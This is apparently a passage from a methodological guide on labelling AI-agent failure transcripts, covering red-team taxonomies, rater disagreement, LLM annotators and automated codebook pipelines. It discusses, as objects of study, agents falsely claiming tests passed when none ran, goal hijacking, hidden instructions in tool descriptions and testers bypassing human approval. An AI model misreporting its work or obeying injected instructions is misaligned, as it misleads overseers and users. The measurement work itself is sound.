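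Each column needs its own rules. For severity, the company could ask what might plausibly happen if someone relied on the agent's output. Wan and colleagues varied their standard with the request. For weapons or hacking requests, they counted a response as a success if it gave steps, even if the steps would not work, but they counted fake news only if it could cause harm. This policy is reasonable, but it combines compliance and consequences in one label. If they had recorded the two separately, a reader who preferred another standard could have recalculated the success rate.

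Wang and colleagues kept some of these questions apart in their study of published incidents. They coded each agent's autonomy separately from how it failed. Coders agreed more closely on autonomy (κ = 0.95) than on any of the 12 failure modes, a difference that a combined code would have hidden.

### How researchers built red-team taxonomies

Some taxonomies describe only the testers. In *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who had attacked language models and shared their results. Using grounded theory, the researchers attached 265 tags to more than 2,000 passages, grouped the tags into 16 categories, and described 12 strategies and 35 techniques. They stopped interviewing when new interviews did little to extend or challenge the categories.

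Two of the researchers coded the first three interviews together and then invited one of the interviewees to join as a coder. The three aligned their coding through discussion, and one of them coded the last 13 interviews alone. Their account of the method includes no agreement score. That is acceptable for a study meant to discover strategies, because a technique belongs in the results even if only one person uses it. But a team that wanted to count the strategies would need an agreement score.

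The interviews may also miss strategies used by people who intend harm. The participants said they meant no harm, and Inie and colleagues made the absence of malice part of their definition of red teaming.

*Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) took a more deductive approach, starting from categories of attack technique in earlier work. In the study, 48 students each spent two hours trying to make a model fail at assigned tasks. The researchers refined the categories using the students' conversations and labelled the conversations by hand. They designed the labels to capture combinations of techniques, so coders did not have to force each conversation into one category.

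Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues) lists 27 failure modes of AI agents. It classifies each as a safety or security failure, and as new with agents or already known from other AI systems. To develop the list, the company's red team interviewed outside developers, consulted experts within Microsoft, reviewed code and designs, and tested some systems. The list was not originally derived from a set of transcripts, and the steps described in the paper do not include a test of agreement between coders.

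The list mixes attacks, errors and conditions. "Agent impersonation" is something an attacker does, "misinterpretation of instructions" is a mistake by the model, and "incorrect permissions" is a fault in the system's setup. A single incident could involve all three, so a coder who had to assign one failure mode to each transcript would often have no good basis for choosing. This is not a problem for an engineer who uses the list to check a design for weaknesses.

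Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) describes the original version as "largely forward-looking" and adds seven categories after a year of red-teaming deployed agents. One is "goal hijacking", in which an attacker redirects what the agent is trying to achieve. Microsoft added it because the original taxonomy did not separate how an attacker compromises an agent from the attacker's aim clearly enough. Some of the new categories still seem to overlap. For example, an outside supplier's tool with hidden instructions in its description could fit both "agentic supply chain compromise" and "MCP / plugin abuse".

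A year of testing is better evidence than forecasts alone, but readers can't check much of it from the announcement. Microsoft writes that the tests confirmed some predictions and falsified others, but doesn't say which. It reports that testers bypassed human approval at "very high frequency" but gives no counts, which would in any case depend on how often they tried. It also gives no figures for how consistently people could apply the new categories.

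### Settle on one label or report the range?

When raters disagree about harm, researchers can settle on one label or report how the ratings were distributed. Weidinger and colleagues combined these approaches in the STAR study. Two annotators rated each of 8,360 conversations on a four-point scale, from "definitely not broken" to "definitely broken", and explained their ratings. If their ratings differed by at least two points, a third person read both explanations and added a third rating, and the researchers kept all three.

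Krippendorff's α was 0.50 on the four-point scale and 0.47 when the ratings were reduced to broken or not broken. The annotators' explanations show that some of the disagreement came from unclear rules, such as whether a fictional story containing harmful stereotypes broke the rule. The procedure also left some disagreements unresolved, because two annotators who chose the two middle ratings were only one point apart but disagreed on whether the rule was broken.

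Other disagreements depended on who was rating. When a conversation targeted a demographic group, members of that group judged the rule broken in 45% of cases. For other annotators, the paper gives inconsistent figures of 30% in the text and 39% in a table, which also lists 41% for hate speech and 41% for stereotypes. The gap was probably about five points, not the 15 implied by the text. It was statistically significant for hate speech but not for stereotypes. Members of the targeted group were more likely to object to indirect references and to supposedly positive stereotypes.

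In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected enough ratings of each conversation to show their whole distribution. They hired 123 people in the United States to rate the same 350 conversations, in which testers had tried to provoke a chatbot. After removing 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast, they had 104 ratings of each conversation. A rating counted as unsafe if the person answered yes to any of 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations.

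Safety experts also labelled the conversations, and they disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of them. Only the experts called the conversation unsafe in 30% of all conversations, and only the majority did in 4%. Using the experts' labels instead of the majority's would therefore raise the share of conversations labelled unsafe by 26 percentage points. The experts write the rating guidelines and presumably know them better, but they may also be more cautious than the people who use chatbots.

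Small panels hide this kind of disagreement. If 45% of a large pool of raters considers a conversation unsafe, a vote of the whole pool will label it safe, but a majority of three raters drawn at random from the pool will label it unsafe about 43% of the time. If a study reports only the majority label of three raters, readers can't tell that the label depended heavily on which raters were drawn.

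Reported distributions are imprecise when groups are small. The racial and ethnic groups in Aroyo and colleagues' study had between 13 and 25 raters each. Even with 25, an evenly split group has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points on a single conversation, so differences between groups are more trustworthy when researchers combine many conversations. Aroyo and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully separate sincere differences of opinion from carelessness or badly designed questions. Researchers could estimate the carelessness by having the same people rate some conversations again a few weeks later. If people contradict their own earlier ratings about as often as they contradict other people's, the disagreement is weak evidence of differences in values.

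A single label is right when facts or rules can settle the question. For example, if coders disagree about whether fiction can break a rule, whoever is responsible for the policy should decide. When opinion on a model's behaviour is divided, the developer still has to make a single decision about whether to release it, and should name the person who decided.

A distribution of ratings is better than a single label when raters understand the rules, have read the same text and still disagree about how harmful it is. Suppose 60% of raters in the group a joke targets find it degrading, but only 20% of all raters do. A majority vote would label the joke harmless, and the developer wouldn't learn who objected.

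The company can use both methods on the same transcript. In the exchange about the lunch program, the model wrote in the release note that all tests pass, but no tests ran, so its response should have one label. Coders can usually determine the tester's strategy from the text as well. Severity is more open to dispute. A developer may consider the false release note trivial because the program only suggests lunch, while a customer may consider it serious because they rely on such notes for other software. The company should report both ratings and who gave them.

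## Can language models apply a codebook as well as people can?

People can read a few hundred of the company's 10,000 transcripts, but a language model can label all of them. Researchers call a model prompted to assign codes an LLM annotator or a judge. Many published failure rates depend on one. MAST's, for example, come from 1,642 transcripts that a model labelled.

### The standard procedure

In *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed most of the usual steps. They studied 214 chatbots that college educators had built and 17,407 messages from conversations with those chatbots. Two of the researchers independently coded a random 10% sample, settled their disagreements, revised the codebook and froze it. They then gave a model the whole codebook, with definitions, examples and exclusion rules, and told it to quote the phrase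 that justified each label. They ran the model three times on the first sample to see which labels changed between runs. One researcher then checked a 10% sample of the model's labels, with extra cases of rare and unstable codes.

A team that adjusts its prompt needs two sets of human-coded transcripts, one for tuning the prompt and another for testing it. In *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 score interviews with mathematics teachers on four themes, from 0 (no evidence) to 2 (explicit evidence). They refined the prompt until the model's agreement with the human scores (κ) passed 0.61 on five interviews, but κ was only 0.49 on 60 new interviews. Five interviews were also too few to choose between versions of the prompt, since four candidate prompts tied on every measure.

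For the company, the prompt would contain the current codebook entry for "claims a check that was not done", including its near misses. The model's answer for run 3077, where the agent edited the code after its last test, might look like this:

| Field | Answer |
|---|---|
| Claim, quoted | "Tests pass." |
| Last change that could alter the program's behaviour | Step 23 |
| Last relevant check | Step 20 |
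| Label | Claims a check that was not done |
| Closest other label, and why it doesn't fit | "Reports a failed check as passed". The tests at step 20 did pass. |

A program can catch invented evidence by confirming that the quoted words appear in the transcript. But no quotation can show that a check is missing, so the form also has a field for step numbers, which a person can look up in a few seconds.

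The test set has to contain enough real cases of the failure. If 5.9% of runs contain it, 200 random transcripts will include about 12 cases. If the model finds 9 of them, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. The company can narrow that range by adding transcripts from groups where the failure is common, as long as it weights the results to correct for the oversampling.

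### Results on agent transcripts

Cemri and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model each transcript together with MAST's definitions. The model's κ with human labels was 0.58 on held-out transcripts. Adding examples from human-labelled transcripts raised κ to 0.77 and accuracy to 94%.

Like percent agreement, accuracy looks high when most failures are absent from most transcripts. The model marked 77% of the failures that people marked (recall), and 83% of its marks matched a human mark (precision). Together with the accuracy, these figures imply that people marked about 16 of every 100 possible failures, and that the model found 12 of those 16 and added about two that people had not marked. So an annotator that always answered "no" would have been right 84% of the time.

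Only 21 transcripts had human labels, so the test set can't have been large. The κ of 0.79 on unfamiliar systems came from human coders, so it isn't evidence of how well the language model annotates.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports higher agreement. In the study, pairs of coding agents added different features to the same program while messaging each other. GPT-5 then labelled the failed runs using a list of ten symptoms, such as both agents building the same thing. It had to cite evidence from the agents' conversation. If only the code showed a problem, it had to treat the run as an ordinary programming failure.

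Human experts independently labelled 50 random runs with the same rubric and agreed with the model on 48 (96%, with a 95% interval of 86% to 99%). But with ten symptoms, the sample has only about five runs per symptom on average, and probably none for the rarest. Khatua and colleagues don't correct the agreement figure for chance or say whether secondary symptoms had to match.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reports mixed results. Models did poorly when they read whole debates between agents and assigned labels directly, especially on the detailed labels. They could sometimes recognise a broad category but struggled to judge whether a later message had repaired an earlier mistake.

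The researchers got better results by splitting the work into steps. A small model summarised each run on a card that listed the errors in each round and the evidence for them, then proposed short tags. Later steps matched the tags to the taxonomy. The researchers compared the final labels with those that three people had settled on for 200 runs. The pipeline's F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.91 on the broad categories and 0.84 on the detailed labels.

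The human annotators' agreement with each other was 0.82 and 0.73, but on a different measure, Jaccard similarity. If *J* is the Jaccard similarity of two sets of labels, their F1 is

2*J* / (1 + *J*).

That converts the human figures to about 0.90 and 0.84. The conversion is only approximate for averages, but it suggests that the pipeline agreed with the settled labels about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

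F1 doesn't correct for chance, though, and some of these categories are very common. Failure to recover from an error appears in 94.9% of the failed runs. Someone who gave every run the same five of the six broad categories, without reading any of the runs, would get an F1 of about 0.77 at the rates the pipeline reported.

The prompt also affected the counts. The instructions for making the cards assumed that the debate had failed, so the researchers used a different prompt for successful debates, one that didn't reveal the outcome. Communication errors were recorded in 34.6% of the successful debates and 18.4% of the failed ones. The researchers attribute the higher rate mostly to the second prompt picking up minor problems, and they advise readers to trust only large differences between the two groups. As in Beesetty's experiment, the effect of a change in instructions could easily be mistaken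 for a difference in behaviour.

### Agreement between copies of one model

Some researchers use several copies of a model in place of several human coders. *SANZARU* (Li, An and Du, 2026) studied teams of three agents that had to defuse a simulated bomb. One agent couldn't hear, one couldn't speak and one couldn't see. The teams lost 771 of 1,512 games, and three copies of Opus 5 independently labelled each loss with one of eight failure modes.

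The prompt was carefully written. The coder had to name the single change that would have saved the game and rule out the closest alternative, and it could answer "Unclear". The prompt also told the coder to ignore anything in the transcript that seemed addressed to it, a sensible precaution because the text came from the agents under study.

All three copies agreed on 616 losses, two agreed on 141, and all three differed on 14, giving a Fleiss' κ of 0.83. This score shows how much the labels vary when one model repeats the task. The same score from three people working separately would be good evidence that the codebook was clear, but three copies of one model have the same training and received the same prompt, so they are likely to misread a rule in the same way. If the company gave its flawed first draft entry to three copies, they might agree on every transcript and all overlook the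 agents that edited their code after the last test.

A fourth pass by the same model settled the disagreements, and a person then reviewed 157 of the cases it had ruled on. Nobody reviewed the other 614 losses, so we can't tell from the study how often all three copies were wrong about the same loss. The fourth pass also overruled a two-to-one majority in 34 of 141 cases, which is a reason not to trust majority votes much. The finding that about 60% of the losses came from communication therefore depends heavily on how one model applies the codebook.

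Tang and colleagues had human scores for every interview, so they could compare consistency with correctness. Running their best prompt ten times on each interview and taking the most common answer raised κ from 0.60 to 0.61, but the share of interviews with all four scores right fell from 47% to 45%. Voting can remove occasional mistakes, but it leaves any that the model makes in most runs. Tang and colleagues suggest using repeated runs instead to find unstable labels and send them to a person.

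Models aren't always consistent, either. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* twice used a model to label 304 debates for agents agreeing too early, with nearly identical definitions. Agreement between the two sets of labels was κ = 0.62. If a company rewords its labeling prompt between two releases of its agent, the measured failure rate could change because of the new wording alone.

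### What social scientists have found

Social scientists started using language models as coders before most agent developers did, and their results are mixed. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence on both sides. In favor of models, it cites Törnberg (2025), who found that they coded political messages on social media better than experts or trained classifiers did, in a setting where the correct answers were known.

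Xiao and colleagues also report good agreement for most of their codes:

| What the coders judged | κ between two people | κ between a person and the model |
|---|---|---|
| What the chatbot's instructions covered | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| How the educator had written the instructions | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| How the educator had tested the chatbot | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Individual messages | 0.89 | 0.71 |

The model did roughly as well as a second person except on individual messages, where it had to decide, for example, whether a user was trying to misuse the chatbot. This exception matters because one of the main findings is that educators had left 74% of such misuse untested. The comparison is also rough because the human scores predate the last revision of the codebook. The scores in the last column may be too high if the person who checked the model's labels could see them while checking, which is unclear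 from the description.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Fall Short in Deductive Coding*, got much worse results. They coded the questions that medical students asked a simulated patient, using 12 codes on which medical experts had agreed almost perfectly. On the four codes that covered 93% of the dialogue, GPT-4o reached a κ of 0.55 to 0.75 with the human labels. BERT, a much smaller language model they had trained on coded dialogue, reached 0.84 to 0.93.

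On the eight rare codes, GPT-4o's κ ranged from 0.11 to 0.50. BERT did better on some of them but scored zero on four. After the researchers gave rare codes more weight in training the small models, κ rose to between 0.18 and 0.36 on three of the worst codes. Training a classifier also requires a large set of coded examples, which the company won't have for a failure it has seen 34 times.

These low scores are partly due to the codes being rare, but the models' errors also followed a pattern. One rare code covers questions that test an idea about the cause of an illness, such as "Does the pain get worse when climbing stairs?" The models often labelled such questions as routine background or as requests for detail about a symptom. The wording fits those codes too, and only the student's reason for asking distinguishes the question from them.

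The researchers then asked the models 12 yes/no questions about each of 500 turns, one for each code. About 60% of the answers were "no", which the researchers describe as a possible bias towards "no", but I think the models were biased towards "yes". Most turns seem to have had a single correct code, so about 11 of every 12 answers should have been "no". By answering "yes" 40% of the time, the models assigned nearly five codes to each turn on average.

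Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ashwin and colleagues in which models over-predicted some categories by more than five to one. If an annotator model overused a code equally for every agent, the company could still compare two agents. Overuse that varies with the text being annotated is a harder problem. Suppose two agents make false claims in 5% of their runs, and the annotator catches 80% of those claims for both. It also wrongly flags 1% of the first agent's honest runs and 4% of the second agent's, because the second agent writes longer and more confident summaries. The measured rates would be 5.0% and 7.8%, although the agents are equally honest. To detect this problem, the company has to test the annotator separately on each agent.

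The models in the medical study were also old by the time it was published, and the researchers gave them no coded examples in the main comparison. GPT-4o was one of the two weakest models in Liu and colleagues' experiment, so current models would probably do better on the medical codes, though how much better isn't known.

### A blind comparison of people and models

All the scores so far are based on the assumption that the human labels are correct. Liu and colleagues tested that assumption by asking an expert to judge human and model coding without knowing which was which.

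The data were 2,560 messages that schoolteachers and other educators had sent to an AI platform. The codebook had 72 codes. A message could receive any number of them and received about two on average. Three trained people applied the codebook after three rounds of practice and discussion. Five models also applied it, all using the same prompt, which contained the full codebook and definitions that the human coders had written.

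The models did badly by the usual measure, Jaccard similarity, which averaged 0.30 between a model's codes and a person's, compared with 0.52 between two people's. The models' codes overlapped more with one another (0.37 to 0.68, depending on the pair) than with the people's. Some of the gap may come from rules that the people worked out together during practice and recorded in a protocol for their own use. The models may not have had all of these rules.

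The expert, an education researcher with school teaching experience who had taken no part in the coding, then compared 855 pairs of code sets. In 555 of the pairs, one set came from a person and the other from a model. The expert could prefer one set, call both adequate, or call neither adequate. In the 515 human–model pairs where the expert had a preference, the expert preferred the human codes 265 times (51.5%) and the model's codes 250 times (48.5%). The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.537).

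That near tie is an average over five very different models:

| Model | Share of decided pairs in which the expert preferred the model |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o | 39.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.3% |

Without GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, the models would have won 171 of 310 pairs (55%), a lead that could still be due to chance (p ≈ 0.08). The result therefore applies only to these five models, and a different selection could have put either side ahead.

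The expert's preferences also varied by code. When only one side had applied the code for English language skills, the expert endorsed 61% of the models' uses and 30% of the human coders'. The human coders had agreed with one another fairly well on that code (0.48), so they seem to have shared a habit of underusing it. For "tiered scaffolding", which means adapting support to students at different levels, the expert endorsed 86% of the disputed human uses and 27% of the models'. These percentages are rough, because half of the codes had 18 or fewer disputed cases.

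The biggest weakness is that the study used only one expert. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that another expert might have sided with the human coders. With a second expert, they could also have measured how often two experts prefer the same set of codes. An expert can prefer one set to another without judging it correct. This expert may also have favoured fuller answers. GPT-4o gave no codes to 40.7% of messages, while people left only 2.2% uncoded, and an expert is unlikely to prefer an empty list.

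Messages from educators are also short and stand alone, at least compared with a coding agent's transcript. The study is good evidence that low agreement with people doesn't prove a model codes badly, but not that models would code long agent runs as well as people do.

### When the human labels are the problem

The company's draft entry shows how human labels can mislead in both directions. The two coders who followed it marked the same 12 of 200 runs but caught only 9 of the 17 real cases. Suppose the company tests two annotators against those labels. One copies the coders exactly, and the other makes no mistakes:

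| Annotator | κ with the coders | Real cases found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the coders | 1.00 | 9 of 17 | 3 |
| Makes no mistakes | 0.59 | 17 of 17 | 0 |

If the company judged by κ, it would choose the annotator that misses almost half of the cases. It might even rewrite the better annotator's prompt until that annotator made the coders' mistakes too. Tuning on human labels carries this risk whenever the coders share a blind spot, because high agreement then means the model has it too.

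A blind review like Liu and colleagues' would help. The company could take the runs where the model and the coders disagree, hide who gave each label, and have someone who knows the code base decide each one. Here the reviewer would find that the faultless annotator was right in all 11 disputed runs.

The reviewer should also read some runs where the coders and the model agree, since shared mistakes never show up as disagreements. In the example, the annotator that copies the coders would have no disputed runs. The doctored transcripts the company made for its human coders, with the agent's real test deleted, would reveal some shared mistakes more directly.

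### Which codes a model can apply

A model's overall score is a poor guide to which codes it can apply well. In Liu and colleagues' study, average overlap between people and models was 0.63 for "grading" and 0.57 for giving feedback to students, tasks that educators usually name outright. Average overlap was below 0.2 for about 35 of the 72 codes, many of which required the coder to work out what a teacher had in mind.

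Khatua and colleagues made the same distinction. They had GPT-5 label the symptoms of failure but read 50 failed runs themselves to decide on the causes. They attributed 42% of those failures to an agent that ignored what its partner had clearly told it. To make that judgement, a coder has to compare what the agent was told with what it did later.

They also found that models had trouble with abstract labels such as "hallucination". For a separate analysis of the agents' messages, they replaced these labels with narrow patterns, such as an unanswered question. The model had to supply at least two exact quotations and leave out the label if the evidence was weak. These rules should reduce false alarms but also miss real cases, so the counts are better read as minimums. As printed, the prompt uses the code C4a both for a false claim that nobody corrected and for repetitive messages. The error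 may be only in the paper, but if the model saw the same text, some false claims may have ended up in the wrong count.

Having few labels helps mainly when the labels are easy to tell apart. In Li and colleagues' medical data, the code for summarising what the patient said was rare, but one model reached a κ of 0.76 on it, presumably because a summary looks different from a question. In a second dataset, no model exceeded 0.44 on the most common type of question, which the models kept confusing with three similar types. Asking a separate yes/no question for each code didn't solve the problem, and most of the rare codes scored below 0.20 that way. The researchers suspect that the models relied more on the codes' names than on their definitions. The company could check for this by replacing a code's name with a neutral label such as "Code 7". If the results change much, the model isn't following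 the definition.

There is less evidence on how the length of a transcript affects coding. Tang and colleagues found that correctly coded interviews were shorter on average, but only by about 40 to 90 tokens (words or parts of words), which is very little for an interview with 11 main questions. The poor results on whole debates, and METR's experience with AI analysts that overlooked large amounts of data, suggest that models perform worse on long records. Neither separates the effect of length from the difficulty of the judgements. The company could separate the two by testing its annotator on short and long runs that contain the same failure.

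To apply a code for untested claims, a model has to find the agent's claim and decide whether the agent ran a relevant test. The claim is explicit and easy to quote, but judging a test's relevance requires some understanding of the software. If a script listed the edits and test commands, as it could for human coders, the model wouldn't have to search the whole run for a missing check.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

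Many teams let the model label the easy cases and send the rest to a person, but it is hard to know which cases are easy. Liu and colleagues had each model report its confidence in every label. With Claude Opus 4.8, people agreed with 83% of the labels at a confidence of 0.9 or above and only 17% of those in the lowest range. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, agreement barely changed between 0.5 and 0.9, so its confidence was almost useless in that range. GPT-4o never reported a confidence above 0.9, so a rule that accepted only labels above 0.9 would have sent every case to a person.

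Li and colleagues tried a similar system on 500 turns of medical dialogue. A small trained classifier coded them all, and the researchers sent an expert any turn where the classifier was unsure or had assigned a rare code. The expert saw suggestions from GPT-4o and made the final decision. Reviewing 44 turns took about 45 minutes and raised κ from 0.62 to 0.66. Accepting GPT-4o's suggestions without the expert left κ at 0.62.

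This kind of system can't catch a rare case when the classifier confidently assigns it a common code. None of the four examples of one rare code seems to have reached the expert, and κ for that code stayed at zero. The company would have the same problem with a false claim that its annotator confidently labeled honest. It should therefore send R.K. a random sample of the runs that the model confidently labeled clean, as well as the doubtful cases.

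## Can language models find the categories themselves?

People can fairly easily check how a model applies a codebook by labelling some of the same transcripts and comparing the results, but it is harder to check a codebook the model wrote. Suppose the company's coders read 100 transcripts and list 14 failure modes, while a model reads the same transcripts and lists 20. The extra ones might be discoveries, existing categories under new names, or harmless behaviour. Nobody has a complete list of the agent's failures to compare them with, because the exercise is meant to produce that list.

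Researchers often measure how closely the model's codes resemble human ones. In *Agent-as-Peer-Debriefer*, Lin, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 code interviews with software professionals, which human analysts had already coded. Only 23.6% of the model's codes resembled a human one. The share rose to 32.3% when the model revised its own codes, and to as much as 46.9% when another agent revised them from a stated perspective, such as what a practitioner could act on. But the codes also became less varied, so the revision may have removed unusual ideas along with poor ones. Lin and colleagues do not call the unmatched codes errors, because a code that no human analyst used can still be valid.

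Chen and colleagues argue that scoring open codes against an expert's list defeats the purpose of open coding, so they compare each coder with a whole group's merged codes. They measure coverage, novelty, which reflects the codes that nobody else found, and divergence, which is how far a coder's emphasis differs from the rest of the group's. Divergence was 64.9% for an ordinary version of their model and 75.7% for one that had read an unrelated conversation, so it can help identify a coder that has gone badly wrong. But novelty can't distinguish a discovery from a mistake, and if most of the group are copies of one model, a coder's agreement with the group is mainly agreement with that model.

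### How AutoTraceGT builds a codebook

Lu and colleagues built AutoTraceGT, a set of language-model agents that carry out the stages of grounded theory on agent transcripts:

1. **Open coding.** An agent reads one transcript in chunks of 50 messages. For each episode it writes a code of two to five words, the step numbers, a quotation and a short memo. Its instructions ban terms such as "hallucination" and tell it to rewrite any code that it could have written before reading the transcript.
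2. **Grouping.** Another agent takes the codes from a batch of 30 transcripts and groups them into categories. It defines each category, lists the codes that support it, and sets aside codes that don't fit anywhere.
3. **Managing the codebook.** A manager compares the new categories with the existing codebook. It can add a category, merge it into an existing one, split it or flag it, and it records each action in a revision log.
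4. **Stopping.** The pipeline draws further batches until additions make up less than 20% of the manager's actions in two consecutive batches.
5. **Writing a theory.** A final agent chooses a core category and explains how the others relate to it.

The revision log serves some of the purposes of decision memos. In one run on a programming agent, the manager added the category "edit application errors" with nine supporting codes. Over the next nine versions of the codebook, it merged ten proposed categories into this one, bringing it to 84 supporting codes. The logged reasons let an outsider question the merges. The category now covers both edits that break the program's syntax and edits to the wrong file. A syntax check would catch only the first kind, so the company would probably want two categories.

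Building a codebook with GPT-5-mini cost between $0.74 and $1.91 and took three to six batches, or about 90 to 180 transcripts from collections of roughly 2,000. A random sample of 180 transcripts still has about a 16% chance of missing a failure that occurs in 1% of runs. Open coding cost around half a cent per transcript, so the company could open-code all 10,000 of its runs for less than $100 if they were of similar length, and it has little reason to stop as soon as the stopping rule is met.

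### How much of the human taxonomies it recovered

Lu and colleagues compared AutoTraceGT's codebooks with a taxonomy that experts had built for three benchmarks. The experts had also written an explanation of what went wrong in each run. The data were 100 failed runs from ALFWorld (simulated household tasks), 50 from GAIA (research questions) and 50 from WebShop (online shopping). GPT-5-mini built the codebooks, and GPT-5 judged whether their categories matched the experts' failure modes and explanations. As a baseline, GPT-5-mini also wrote a codebook in one pass from as many transcripts as fit in a single prompt.

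| Benchmark | Human failure modes recovered: AutoTraceGT | Human failure modes recovered: one pass | Human explanations matched: AutoTraceGT | Human explanations matched: one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 75.0% | 60.0% | 82.4% | 60.8% |
| GAIA | 73.7% | 54.5% | 58.0% | 46.0% |
| WebShop | 90.9% | 63.6% | 87.9% | 78.8% |

The percentages are hard to reconcile with the sizes of the lists. For example, 75.0% of the 15 human failure modes for ALFWorld would be 11.25 modes. The percentages may be averages over several comparisons, so small differences between them don't mean much.

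On GAIA, the codebook recovered nearly three-quarters of the failure modes but left 42% of the individual explanations unmatched. It may have missed common failure modes, or its categories may have left out details that the explanations contained. Missing a common failure would take more work to fix than describing one loosely.

AutoTraceGT did better than the one-pass baseline on both measures, but it also produced longer lists (13 to 20 categories instead of 10 to 12), which have more chances to match a human category. On ALFWorld, 70% of the baseline's categories matched a human one, compared with 60% of AutoTraceGT's.

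The comparison also needs a human baseline. Lin and colleagues cite a study in which researchers from different institutions produced substantively different codebooks from the same data. AutoTraceGT's 75% on ALFWorld would be excellent if a second team of experts had recovered only 70% of the first team's failure modes, but poor if they had recovered 95%.

### What counts as a match

A language model judged whether human failure modes matched machine categories, so Lu and colleagues had two graduate students check 100 of these pairs, half of which the model had labeled matches. The students' agreement with each other (κ) was 0.74, and their agreement with the model was 0.66 and 0.76. The first student rejected only 4 of the model's 50 matches but accepted 13 of the 50 pairs it had rejected, and the second rejected 3 and accepted 9.

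The judge was therefore stricter than the students, so it is unlikely to have inflated the recovery figures. But the check also shows that those figures depend heavily on the standard for a match. On ALFWorld, each human failure mode could match any of 20 machine categories, and one match is enough. Even the stricter student accepted 9 of 50 pairs that the judge had rejected. If those pairs were typical, applying that student's standard throughout would find a match for nearly every human failure mode.

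The students also reviewed the 17 machine categories that matched nothing in the human taxonomy. Both considered all 17 to be real behaviours, and they agreed that 14 were failures. This is encouraging, but they read each category alongside the pipeline's memos, which could have persuaded them. Mixing in a few invented categories, with memos written just as confidently, would have shown whether the students were willing to reject any.

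### Can the manager create its own saturation?

The manager is instructed to merge a new category into an existing one whenever the two are compatible. This could make saturation meaningless, because a manager that merged everything would stop adding categories after the first batch, whatever the transcripts contained.

To test for this, Lu and colleagues reran the later stages on the programming transcripts with a prompt that gave adding and merging equal weight. Additions made up 12.9% of the manager's actions on average, compared with 12.5% before, and the run still met the stopping rule. The original instruction therefore doesn't seem to have caused the stop, but it did affect the codebook, which had 26 categories under the new prompt instead of 20.

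The two codebooks had a similarity score of 0.957, but even codebooks from different datasets or models typically score about 0.79. The score compares whole codebooks, so it can't show whether the six extra categories are near-duplicates or failures that the first codebook included in broader categories.

The stopping rule is also lenient. If the manager handles ten proposals per batch, it can add one new category in every batch and still meet the rule. In 12 runs on the programming transcripts, the share of additions among the manager's last actions ranged from almost none to 16.7%, with a median of 5.6%. When Lu and colleagues lowered the threshold to 10%, GPT-4.1-mini needed an average of seven more batches, or about 210 more transcripts.

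If the model doesn't distinguish between an agent that never tested its code and one that tested it and then made a harmful edit, neither changing the rule nor adding more batches will produce separate categories for them. A different model might separate them. Gemini 3 Flash produced a median of 11 categories from the same programming data, but a shorter list could reflect either broader categories or missed failures.

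Lu and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't need a human taxonomy. They had models label the first half of each run with AutoTraceGT's categories, then trained a classifier to predict from those labels whether the run would fail. For comparison, they used a simpler codebook that a model had written from a few example transcripts. Across four models and three benchmarks, AutoTraceGT's categories gave better predictions in 7 of 12 comparisons on a measure suited to uneven numbers of successes and failures. The simpler codebook gave better predictions with all four models on customer-service tasks. Combining the two codebooks often predicted failure better than using either alone, which suggests that each contained useful information the other lacked.

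Prediction is a useful check, but it favours categories associated with failing the task. It could undervalue a category for false reports of testing, because these also occur in runs that pass.

### AdaMAST's fixed axes and model annotators

In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) fix the top level of the taxonomy in advance. Their pipeline, AdaMAST, sorts failures by the repair they need. System-level failures need changes to the software around the agents, role-specific failures need changes to one agent's job, and domain-specific failures need more knowledge about the task. A model then writes the codes under each heading. It wrote 13 role-specific codes for a team of agents for programming competitions and none for a mathematics system without distinct roles.

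No person writes the codes or labels individual transcripts. The model first proposes common system-level and domain-specific problems, then keeps those for which it finds evidence. This is partly deductive coding, because some of the codes don't originate in the transcripts. It can save time, but the model may search more thoroughly for the failures it proposed than for others.

Before the pipeline accepts a taxonomy, four language models apply it to five transcripts that were not used to write it. They first look for errors independently, then settle which errors to count, sort them under the three broad headings and assign codes. The taxonomy passes if it covers enough of the errors and the models' average pairwise κ for the headings is at least 0.75. Otherwise the pipeline merges, adds or relabels codes and tries again, for up to five rounds.

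This resembles the way MAST's human annotators revised their definitions, and the score is weak evidence of reliability for the same reasons. The score also covers only the three headings, so the models could pass while disagreeing about the individual codes. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that the gate tests whether models can apply the taxonomy consistently, not whether the codes are correct.

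TRAIL is a set of 117 transcripts that four software engineers annotated using 20 hand-made categories. A panel of four models labelled the transcripts twice, once with AdaMAST's 29 codes and once with the hand-made categories. The panel's agreement with the engineers (κ) was 0.682 with AdaMAST's codes and 0.516 with the hand-made categories.

This doesn't mean that AdaMAST described the failures better than the experts did. The scores measure agreement on three broad areas (reasoning, planning and system). On TRAIL's 20 categories, κ was only about 0.34. AdaMAST's codes are often more specific, which may make them easier for models to apply. For example, it has separate codes for misreading an image and for extracting the wrong text, where TRAIL has one category for misinterpreting a tool's output.

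The κ of 0.682 also depends on counting an area as present if any one of the four models marked it. Requiring two models to mark it lowered κ to 0.500, and requiring three lowered it to 0.307. When the models had to quote evidence and discuss their labels, κ under the two-model rule rose to 0.725.

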